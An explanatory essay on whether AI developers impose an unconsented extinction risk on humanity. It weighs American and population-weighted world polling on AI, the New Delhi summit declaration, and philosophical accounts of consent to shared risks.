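# Population-weighted world opinion on AI and the claim that most of humanity does not want the risk

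## The argument that AI developers impose an unwanted risk on humanity

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Critics, some of whom have worked at these companies, say the developers expose everyone alive to a catastrophe risk, meaning a chance that advanced AI kills most or all people or permanently removes human control. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and that humanity never agreed to the risk and doesn't want it.

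The evidence on whether humanity wants the risk from AI depends a good deal on which countries pollsters survey. When the Pew Research Center asks people in the United States how they feel about AI, the most common answer is "more concerned than excited." In China and India, large majorities of the people the polling company Ipsos surveys see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. China and India together have more than a third of the world's population, and the United States has about 4 percent.

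### Four premises

The complaint about permission is the imposition argument. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Frontier developers knowingly create a catastrophe risk.
2. The risk falls on everyone.
3. Most people do not accept the risk.
4. Imposing such a risk on people who do not accept it is wrong.

So developers wrong most of humanity by carrying on.

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from the industry itself. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports three executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk of xAI and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also signed a 2023 letter calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so "knowingly" is a reasonable word. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried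 about AI killing us all*, recounts that in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for human extinction within a decade. All of these estimates are individual guesses, and they don't measure quite the same thing. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25 percent as the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction.

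Many people reject premise 1. Franzen does, and worries more about humans using AI to oppress and kill other humans. For those who reject the premise, the argument fails whatever most people in the world think, so the dispute over world opinion is among people who believe the risk is real or grant it for the sake of argument.

Premise 2 follows almost from the meaning of catastrophe risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Whitworth interviewed, compares the situation to the whole world boarding a plane that will take off and never land. Ordinary passengers can stay at home, but nobody can opt out of this flight. The benefits may not spread as evenly as the risk. One opponent of the race argues in *The Perpetual Technological Cage* that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the upside. Premise 2 also means that American opinion alone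 is not enough. Because the danger falls on everyone, a farmer in Bihar has as much standing to accept or object to it as a programmer in San Francisco.

Premise 4 is the moral principle, and it depends heavily on the word "such". Most people don't consider it wrong to drive to work, even though driving puts pedestrians at a small risk without their consent. Far fewer would tolerate someone imposing a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody.

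### Russell's complaint about permission

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, is one of the most prominent people to object that AI developers are imposing a risk on humanity without its permission. His earlier argument did not depend on permission or on public opinion about AI. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that further development toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant respect) posed an "unacceptable risk" at current levels of safety. He proposed that developers be required to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as governments already require for nuclear power, aviation and medicines.

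He still makes this argument in Whitworth's interview. He reasons that if people tolerate a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the tolerable chance of extinction lies between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes current AI 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That multiple is oddly low, because it implies a risk of about one in a thousand. A ten percent risk spread over ten years would put AI a million to ten million times over the limit. The claim in the title of the Current Affairs essay *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* also doesn't depend on polling.

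The complaint about permission differs because it depends on what people have agreed to. Speaking to Whitworth about "accelerationists", who want companies to build AI as fast as possible and without regulation, Russell asked what gave them the right to make the human race go extinct "without asking us." On the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he said that greed was driving companies to run a risk of extinction worse than Russian roulette, "even according to the people developing the technology without our permission." Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers kills about 17 percent of the time. Amodei's and Musk's estimates are worse than that, but Pichai's is not. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says the executives' own estimates of the chance of extinction range from 10 to 50 percent.

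In February 2026 Russell used the same image in New Delhi, where India was hosting an international AI summit. He told AFP, in an interview that ran in Courthouse News as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth." This shifts the blame from companies to governments. Russell believes that each of the chief executives wants to disarm but can't do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried. This complicates premise 1 a little, because the companies know about the risk, but on Russell's account no single company could end the race by dropping out.

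India was also an awkward place to argue that people don't want AI. Its IT minister told the summit that the country expected more than $200 billion of AI investment over two years, and *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) describes the government's approach as largely deregulatory. But the public may not share the government's enthusiasm, and fear of mass redundancies had just driven down shares in India's outsourcing firms. Russell said he sensed a growing backlash against AI, "particularly among younger people," but he gave AFP no figures. He described them as resenting machines taking over human thinking, which is different from refusing a risk of extinction.

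### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known written demand for public permission is the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched it in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the full one-sentence text. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in."

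The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures. Altman and Amodei did not sign. Russell, who did, has resisted calling it a ban. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he says AGI should come only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts.

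One condition could be met without the other. Scientists might agree that a system is safe while the public still does not want it, or the public might want a system that scientists expect to kill people. In the second case, buy-in would be real but would not reduce the danger. The statement also does not define "public", set a threshold for "strong", or give a method for finding out whether the world, or one country, has bought in.

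Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said in the press release that nobody developing these AI systems had been asking humanity if this was OK. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said. But the institute had polled 2,000 adults in the United States, not people worldwide.

### What the American poll measured

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the results of a poll conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Respondents received brief descriptions of the key terms and answered questions about benefits as well as risks. Sixty-four percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. For less advanced "expert-level" AI, 40 percent wanted developers to wait for proof and another 17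 percent said they should never build it. Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible." Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development.

Respondents also rated reasons for not developing advanced AI, and they gave the highest ratings to human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. This helps the imposition argument because it suggests that these Americans objected to something like catastrophe risk, not just to uses such as chatbots in schools.

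This is decent evidence about Americans, with reservations. The institute campaigns for the answer it got. "Until proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to, and agreeing to it doesn't show how much risk a person would accept without proof of safety in exchange for cures and abundance. People have also stretched the numbers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned the 5 percent into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts the roughly three in ten who chose neither speed nor a halt as opponents of a race. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (thezvi) presents the 64 percent as agreement with the whole statement, although the result covers only safety and not public buy-in. The sentence also omits that the respondents were all American.

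The poll is weak evidence about humanity, and the other surveys the Future of Life Institute cites beside it don't help, because they also covered only US adults. Those surveys show a more divided country than the poll does. Quinnipiac University found in April 2025 that 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, while 38 percent expected more good than harm. YouGov found in March 2025 that 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race, while most did not report that concern.

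Premise 3 is a claim about numbers, and it has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that most people have never agreed to the risk. That is almost certainly true, since nobody has held a vote, and it is enough to support Russell's phrase "without asking us". Aguirre makes the stronger claim that people would say no to the risk and already have. Survey answers from places like Jakarta or Lagos could count against that claim.

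### Adding up countries

Anyone who wants to test the strong reading has to combine national results into one figure, and the choice of method can flip the answer. Suppose the world has two countries. Bigland has 90 million people, of whom 70 percent accept the risk. Smalland has 10 million, of whom 20 percent do. A country average treats the two as equals and gives 45 percent, so most of the world appears to refuse. A population-weighted result counts each country in proportion to its population. With $n_i$ for the population of country $i$ and $p_i$ for the share of its people who accept, the formula is

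$$\frac{\sum_i n_i p_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{90 \times 70\% + 10 \times 20\%}{100} = 65\%,$$

and most of the world now appears to accept. No one has changed their mind in between.

Pollsters often report the median across countries instead, which is the middle value when the national results are ranked. With only two countries, the median equals the average, so a third is needed to show the difference. Suppose the third country, Tinyland, also has 10 million people, 30 percent of whom accept the risk.

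| Method | Bigland and Smalland | With Tinyland added |
|---|---|---|
| Country average | 45% | 40% |
| Median of countries | 45% | 30% |
| Population-weighted result | 65% | 62% |

A country average or median describes what is typical of countries. The population-weighted result estimates what share of people hold a view, which is what "most people" in premise 3 refers to. But weighting also makes a world figure only about as reliable as the polling in the largest countries. If the survey in Bigland is off by 10 points, the two-country weighted result moves by 9 points and the country average by only 5.

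### What would count as consent

Even a solid world majority would not settle what its members had agreed to. Actual consent is permission that a person has given. Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely while understanding the risk. Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if informed, whether or not anyone asks. A patient who signs a hospital form without reading it has given actual but not informed consent. Doctors treating an unconscious patient may have only hypothetical consent to rely on.

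People who take the imposition argument seriously disagree about premise 3 and about how much the argument depends on it. Some say the argument fails if every person is counted equally, because optimism in populous countries then outweighs worry in rich ones. On this view, most of humanity accepts AI development, and critics who speak for "humanity" are really speaking for a Western minority.

Others reply that even a majority could not consent for everyone, because the people who refuse the risk would still bear it. On this view, acceptance by four billion people would not make it permissible to impose the risk on someone who refused.

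The remaining position is that people who approve of AI without knowing the risk haven't accepted that risk. Someone who tells a pollster that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks may be thinking of translation apps and crop advice, and may never have heard that developers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 25 percent.

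## The case that a world majority accepts AI development

The argument that a world majority accepts AI development rests on a premise its opponents already accept, that a farmer in Bihar has the same standing as a programmer in San Francisco. Equal standing requires giving India about four times the weight of the United States, because it has about four times as many people. Some of the most populous countries are also among those where people like AI most, so applying the critics' premise consistently seems to produce a majority that accepts AI development.

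Officials have come close to saying this. After the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India's state broadcaster reported a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for economic growth and social good (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). But a consensus among governments does not show that most people accept a chance of extinction. The argument from population is therefore best treated as a claim to test, not as any official's position.

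The modest version of this case is only that Anthony Aguirre is wrong to claim that humanity has been asked about the risk and finds it unacceptable. The ambitious version is that most people accept AI development and that developers therefore have the world's permission, or something close to it. The modest version is much easier to defend, because solid evidence of optimism in Asia is enough to put the burden of proof back on critics who polled only Americans. The ambitious version requires polls to show a world majority in favor of AI development, and it also requires those answers to mean that people accept the risk.

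### Weighting the Ipsos results

The most useful numbers come from the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, a survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The share who agreed was 85 percent in China, 80 percent in India, 77 percent in Indonesia and 38 percent in the United States. The country average, which Ipsos does not weight by population, was 55 percent.

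Reweighting takes three steps. The first is to work out what the other 28 countries look like. If all 32 average 55 percent, then the other 28 average

$$\frac{32 \times 55 - (85 + 80 + 77 + 38)}{28} \approx 53\%.$$

The other countries in Ipsos's 2025 survey have about 1.43 billion people between them. Ipsos changes its list of countries slightly from year to year, but this total is close enough for a rough calculation. The weighting in the table uses United Nations population estimates for 2023.

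| Country | Population (millions) | Share who agree | People who agree (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,423 | 85% | 1,209 |
| India | 1,438 | 80% | 1,150 |
| Indonesia | 281 | 77% | 217 |
| United States | 343 | 38% | 131 |
| Other 28 countries (estimate) | 1,430 | 53% | 756 |
| All 32 countries | 4,915 | 70% | 3,463 |

The population-weighted result is about 70 percent, 15 points above the country average. China and India account for essentially all of the difference. Without them, the calculation becomes

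$$\frac{217 + 131 + 756}{281 + 343 + 1430} = \frac{1104}{2054} \approx 54\%,$$

which is almost exactly where the country average started.

The overall estimate of 70 percent is more reliable than the 54 percent estimate that excludes China and India. The 53 percent figure for the other 28 countries is an unweighted mean, and Brazil or Japan may differ from it. If the true weighted figure for those countries were between 40 and 65 percent, the overall result would still fall between 67 and 74 percent. The result without China and India would range from 45 to 62 percent, so it is not reliable evidence of a majority in the rest of the surveyed world.

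The majority depends on China and India, which critics might count against it, but that dependence is no reason to ignore more than a third of humanity. Whether a world majority should also have to be spread across many countries is a question about counting rules. A better objection is that the surveys in China and India could be wrong, since Ipsos respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban, educated and connected than their neighbours. For the overall result to drop below half, though, the surveys would have to be off by 35 points across two countries with nearly three billion people, with true agreement at about 47 percent instead of 82 percent.

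Ipsos also surveyed only 32 countries. If children in those countries shared the views of adults, 3.46 billion people would agree, or 43 percent of humanity. Reaching half would take about 580 million more, a little under one in five of the 3.2 billion people in the countries Ipsos did not survey. That is a small share, but assuming that many would agree is an extrapolation, and the unsurveyed countries include Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Nigeria.

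Nigeria is often listed among the populous, optimistic countries. Adding its 228 million people would move the result for the surveyed countries to 67 percent if every Nigerian disagreed and to 72 percent if every Nigerian agreed. Other polling points towards agreement. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Nigeria and India among the countries where more than 60 percent expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States, 67 percent expect the opposite. A separate Ipsos (2026) survey of 21 countries, conducted for Google, found that respondents preferred advances through AI to protecting the industries it disrupts. However, Google sells AI, and a preference about industries is weak evidence of what people think about risks to human survival.

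People in these optimistic countries also worry about AI. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI products rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2 points. Across all countries surveyed, the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks fell from 59 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026, though some of that drop may come from changes in the list of countries. Even so, anyone who treats today's majority as lasting permission has to explain what should happen if people change their minds.

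### A larger study with smaller majorities

A second source covers more countries and includes Nigeria, though not Indonesia. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study for the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. Of those surveyed, 42 percent believed the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 32 percent believed the opposite, and 26 percent thought the two were balanced.

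The 42 percent is well short of the Ipsos average, probably in part because the questions differ. Ipsos asks people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement, while Gillespie and colleagues recorded a middle position, which a quarter of respondents took. Some of them would presumably have agreed with the Ipsos statement, which suggests that part of the Ipsos majority is fairly lukewarm.

Richer and poorer countries differ here too. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in advanced economies were almost evenly split, with 38 percent seeing more benefit and 37 percent more risk. In emerging economies, half saw more benefit, and the overall totals imply that only about a quarter saw more risk. The survey covered roughly a thousand people in each of 47 countries, 30 of them advanced economies, so its totals are in effect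 country averages.

Weighting the two groups by population changes the picture less than it did with Ipsos. The 17 emerging economies have about 3.9 billion people and the 30 advanced ones about 1.1 billion, so

$$\frac{3.93 \times 50\% + 1.06 \times 38\%}{3.93 + 1.06} \approx 47\%.$$

On the same weights, about 26 percent see more risk than benefit, so those who see more benefit have a clear lead but not a majority. Their true share is probably higher, because the researchers name China, India and Nigeria among six emerging economies whose people were consistently more positive than the rest, and China and India make up most of the group's population. Only 10 percent of people in China thought the risks outweighed the benefits, according to the country summary of *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025). The University of Melbourne and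 KPMG reported 46 percent for Australia. The study comfortably supports the modest version, since far more people lean towards AI than against it, but leaves some doubt about whether more than half of humanity would say that the benefits are greater.

The study's most promising figures for the ambitious version of the claim are those on acceptance. Gillespie and colleagues found that 72 percent of people accepted the use of AI, with 84 percent in emerging economies, 65 percent in advanced ones, and 92 percent in China. A claim of world permission would need majorities like these, but the researchers count even low levels of acceptance, and most respondents reported only low or moderate acceptance and approval. In advanced economies, only 38 percent think AI does more good than harm, far fewer than the 65 percent who accept it. Some of those who accept it may be resigned to something they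 expect to happen anyway, without having agreed to it.

The study also shows how quickly a favourable majority can disappear. Gillespie and colleagues had asked similar questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In Brazil, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 percent to 44 percent over the next two years, while the share who felt worried rose from half to three quarters. The argument relies on populous emerging economies like Brazil, which is one of the world's ten most populous countries. If opinion in China and India fell as far, the weighted Ipsos result would drop from 70 percent to about 55 percent.

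### Why poorer countries may have more to gain

If people in poorer countries have good reasons for their optimism about AI, it carries more weight than if they are simply less well informed. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers greater relative benefits in emerging economies, where people see it as a way to speed up economic progress and improve their quality of life.

An AI system that answers medical questions may be the only source of medical advice in a district with one doctor for tens of thousands of people, whereas most people in a rich city can already see a doctor. AI could similarly provide tutoring where classes are very large, and legal or farming advice where nobody offers it. A given improvement in income or health also tends to matter more to someone who starts with less, and economists build this into their models of how much risk would be worth taking.

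The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) asked people about these expectations in its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), which covered 21 countries that hold 63 percent of the world's population. UNDP grouped the results by the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines measures of health, education and living standards. In countries with low or medium HDI, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to make them more productive, according to UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025).

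People in these countries also expected to start using AI soon. The business newsletter Tech Brew (2025) reports that 14.4 percent of respondents in low- and medium-HDI countries had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month, and around two thirds expected to within a year. The gap was smaller in very high-HDI countries, which include the United States and most of Europe, where 19 percent had used it and 45.9 percent expected to.

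Respondents were surprisingly optimistic about jobs. Half thought that AI could automate their jobs, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the survey. Yet six in ten expected AI to have a positive effect on their employment, and only 13 percent thought it could lead to job losses. Someone can hold both views by expecting AI to take over tasks and create better work, but that expectation rests on a good deal of hope.

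These expectations give the population argument its moral weight. If the world halted advanced AI because American and European majorities wanted it to, much of the harm from waiting would fall on people in poorer countries who had hoped for better schools, clinics and wages, and nobody would have asked them either. Someone who objects to imposing risks without permission has at least some reason to worry about imposing delay without permission. The two are not equal, since extinction is permanent and a delay need not be, but poor people also die of diseases that faster progress might cure.

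The expected gains may not arrive, though. In Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*, Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, lead author of a UN report that drew on the UNDP survey, warns that societies could repeat an old pattern of unequal progress if they put technology before people. Stanford HAI finds that AI adoption across whole populations rises with a country's income per person, regardless of what workers report in online surveys. Only one in seven people in the poorer countries used AI for work, health or education, so much of the enthusiasm UNDP recorded was for benefits people had yet to experience.

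### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

Defenders of the view can also point to what governments do on behalf of their citizens. The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Eighty-six countries and two international organisations had endorsed its joint declaration by February 21, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). The Indian outlet NewsX lists the United States, Russia and China among the signatories. Those three countries and India, the host, have about 41 percent of the world's population.

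The participants wrote that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity," under a Sanskrit motto meaning welfare and happiness for all. They also wanted to enable all countries "to develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens." These aims are far from a prohibition on advanced AI. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" and said it had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments.

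In Asia, there is some reason to treat a government's enthusiasm for AI as evidence of what its people want. Stanford HAI reports that 76 percent of Indonesians trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54 percent across the countries surveyed. Gillespie and colleagues found that most people in India and China had at least moderate confidence in their governments to develop and use AI in the public interest. When people trust a government on an issue and largely share its optimism, its signature at least doesn't appear to go against their wishes.

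A government's endorsement of an AI declaration is very weak evidence of what its public thinks, because governments with sceptical publics and governments with enthusiastic ones both sign. The United States endorsed the same declaration as Indonesia, yet only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and 38 percent see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Governments also have their own reasons to want AI, such as investment and military power, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out.

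The declaration's text also has limited force. Its principles on AI development, access, trust and international cooperation are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* explains. A government can agree to share AI's benefits without deciding how much danger its citizens should face. The declaration adds little to the surveys as evidence of consent, although it does show that the world's governments have not taken up the call for a prohibition.

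### From approving of products to accepting the risk

Defenders of the ambitious version still have to show that people who approve of AI products have also accepted a risk of catastrophe, and the answers behind the 70 percent don't show this. Ipsos asked about products and services. Gillespie and colleagues asked about risks such as job loss, misinformation, cyberattacks and loss of privacy, which are serious but leave humanity alive and in charge. A mother in Lagos can consistently want an AI tutor for her children and refuse a one-in-ten chance that AI kills them. A defender might reply that the tutor and the danger come from the same companies and research, so nobody can have one without the other. That reply would hold if useful tutors required ever more powerful systems, but a country could keep the AI it has and still oppose building superintelligence. Even if the two were inseparable,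 the mother would have to be willing to accept both, and asking whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks doesn't measure that.

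## The case that a majority cannot consent for everyone

Suppose a future survey asked people everywhere, including the mother in Lagos, the right question, and most said they would take a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for AI's possible benefits. Critics of the developers could still reply that the people who said no have not accepted the risk. On this view, the imposition argument does not depend on premise 3, that most people do not accept the risk. It requires only that some people refuse, because developers wrong each of those people separately.

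The idea comes from medicine, where consent is personal. One patient's agreement to an operation does not permit the surgeon to operate on another patient, and neither would a vote by the whole ward. Under the Nuremberg Code, a set of research rules written in response to Nazi medical experiments, "the voluntary consent of the human subject" is absolutely essential, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts. This means that the person who undergoes the experiment must agree to it, and nobody else can consent for them.

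In populous countries, even a small minority is a lot of people. China has roughly 1.1 billion adults. If only 10 percent of them object to the risk, that is about 110 million people, more than the population of Germany.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) of why numbers may not settle the matter. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can fix it. If the managers send him in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If they release the gas outside, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, which comes to ten expected deaths, compared with 0.9 if the repairman goes. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. The neighbours would presumably win a vote by 10,000 to one, but that would not mean the repairman had agreed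 to go.

Unlike the neighbours, people who favour AI development would run the risk themselves. That makes them less selfish, but it doesn't mean they can accept the risk on behalf of people who refuse it.

Survey answers are also hard to treat as permission, even from the people who gave them. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, people give valid consent only if they understand that they are giving it, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. Whatever they know about the risk, Ipsos respondents don't think of ticking "agree" as authorising OpenAI to do anything, and ticking "disagree" doesn't stop developers from carrying on.

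### The taxi driver who asks

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest family members as a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would decline.

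Häggström then compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5 model. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver, for three reasons: nobody can reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe from a new AI model, the stakes are far greater than in the taxi, and the driver at least asks, while Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

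Greater stakes can also be a reason to take the risk. The taxi decision is easy partly because five minutes is worth so little. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, jumping might be reasonable, and people who expect AI to cure diseases think humanity is in something like that position. The driver should still ask. If two passengers said yes and the third said no, the refusal would be decisive when the jump only saved five minutes, but many people would hesitate when it might save a dying passenger, even though the third passenger has not consented in either case. Someone who thinks consent is all that matters has trouble explaining that hesitation.

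OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper. No catastrophe followed, but that doesn't show the release was right. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a heavy load over an unreinforced bridge with a 50 percent chance of collapse. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say the engineer acted wrongly.

Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman would act immorally by risking Häggström's life without his informed consent. He then concedes that informed consent doesn't transfer well from medicine to large engineering projects. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes proposals to use it to legitimise the risks of new technology. But if every affected person gets a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. Any weaker rule, in a phrase Häggström takes from Hansson, "leaves individuals without the right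 to opt out" and so isn't informed consent.

Hansson, who made this argument in 2006, also objected that informed consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. For AI, a choice between building superintelligence and not building it leaves out slower development, narrower systems and different owners. A farmer who would refuse the current race might accept one of these alternatives.

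### Vetoes and everyday risks

The veto problem is the main objection to this view, and it applies well beyond engineering projects. If nobody may endanger anyone who hasn't agreed, one resident could stop everyone else from driving through town or stop a neighbour from heating a house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates." Decker applies the point to AI in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that people who stop to talk may pass on the flu, so the fact that AI developers risk other people's lives isn't enough to settle whether they may do so.

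An obvious repair is to ignore small probabilities, but it is hard to say where the cut-off should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) sets out a puzzle from the philosopher Robert Nozick. People who believe in strict rights hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since they make no exception for small harms, they have no obvious basis for making one for small risks, and the cut-off has to come from outside the theory of rights.

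Critics of AI developers can answer that catastrophe is irreversible, which distinguishes AI from driving, but only for risks that threaten everyone at once. A pedestrian's death is irreversible too, and most people still allow driving, but the survivors of a car crash can learn from it. Engineers tested airbags on dummies before putting them in cars, found that the bags still injured people in real accidents, and used those accidents to improve the design. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate the victims or write better rules.

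A second reply is that nobody can escape the risk from AI. This is true, and it rules out the common excuse that people who dislike a danger can move away from it. But it does little to show that imposing the risk requires everyone's consent. People can't escape the effects of other people's carbon emissions either, and few conclude that each person on Earth may veto every coal fire.

The size of the risk is the best answer to the veto objection. Häggström agrees that some risks are too small to matter. He wouldn't object if GPT-5 had a one in $10^{30}$ chance of ending civilisation, since he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. He is less sure about a chance of one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths, but he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities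 by enormous losses leads to strange results elsewhere. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it.

Traffic gives a sense of scale. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade works out at a yearly risk of at least

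$$1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 1.05\%,$$

or about one in 95. For any one person, then, AI would be more than 70 times as dangerous as all the world's traffic. And a single driver contributes almost nothing to the traffic risk, while a handful of companies create most of the AI risk.

Agreeing to the risk of one release also doesn't mean agreeing to the combined risk of many. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving $n$ releases would be $0.98^n$, which falls below half at the 35th release.

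The veto objection therefore fails when the risk is 10 percent and succeeds when it is one in a billion. This means the personal view of consent does not need opinion polls, but it still depends on uncertain estimates of the danger.

### Collective decisions about geoengineering

If individual vetoes are unworkable, something else has to replace everyone's agreement. The nearest parallel is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate system to counter climate change, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Like superintelligence, it could affect everyone alive and everyone born later. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines three kinds of consent that might justify geoengineering and finds problems with each.

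Explicit consent requires asking people. Wong thinks getting it from everyone is practically impossible, and future generations can't give it at all. Even those who say yes may not have chosen freely if they had no way to opt out.

Implied consent means inferring agreement from how people behave in similar situations. For instance, someone might argue that people who buy AI subscriptions have accepted the risks that come with them. Wong objects that this inference requires a technology of comparable risk that people have already accepted, and that people may apply different values when shopping than they do elsewhere. Relying on implied consent also lets experts decide what everyone else has agreed to. It's hard to think of a risk comparable to AI's that the public has knowingly accepted.

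Hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to under suitable conditions, avoids the difficulty of asking eight billion people. But nobody has actually agreed, and people with different ideas of a good life might never agree, however well they reasoned.

Wong describes how David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, who proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research in 2009, had moved to political legitimacy by 2013. They argued that a decision is acceptable if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong doesn't endorse this or any other model. He argues that people who insist on explicit consent usually assume participatory democracy, in which those affected take part directly, while people who prefer representative government may accept less. When Stuart Russell complains that companies are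 risking extinction "without asking us", a supporter of representative government could reply that asking elected governments would be enough. But no body that represents everyone has authorised the companies to take that risk.

Häggström ends up close to this position. He drops the demand for each person's informed consent but says companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large." Even if AI goes well, he expects it to upend the job market and transform every part of society. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject, but writes that at present "we have none of this."

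This weaker position is sensible, but it again lets a majority decide for everyone. A person who voted against the risk would still have to bear it if the other side won. An election differs from a poll in that voters know they are deciding something, hear arguments first and can reverse the decision later, at least until the catastrophe happens. Whether approval should require more than a simple majority is a separate question about voting rules.

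Elections are also national, so an American election about AI could represent at most 4 percent of the people at risk. After the New Delhi summit, *Crossed Wires*, a column in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, asked when "the rest of us" had consented to AI and called for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. No existing institution could hold a fair one worldwide, but the column shows that the complaint about consent isn't confined to Europe and the United States.

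### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson offers a different solution, which depends more on what people get than on what they agree to. He starts from a right not to have other people's actions put one's health or property at risk. This right is prima facie, meaning that good enough reasons can override it, and he tries out several rules for when they do.

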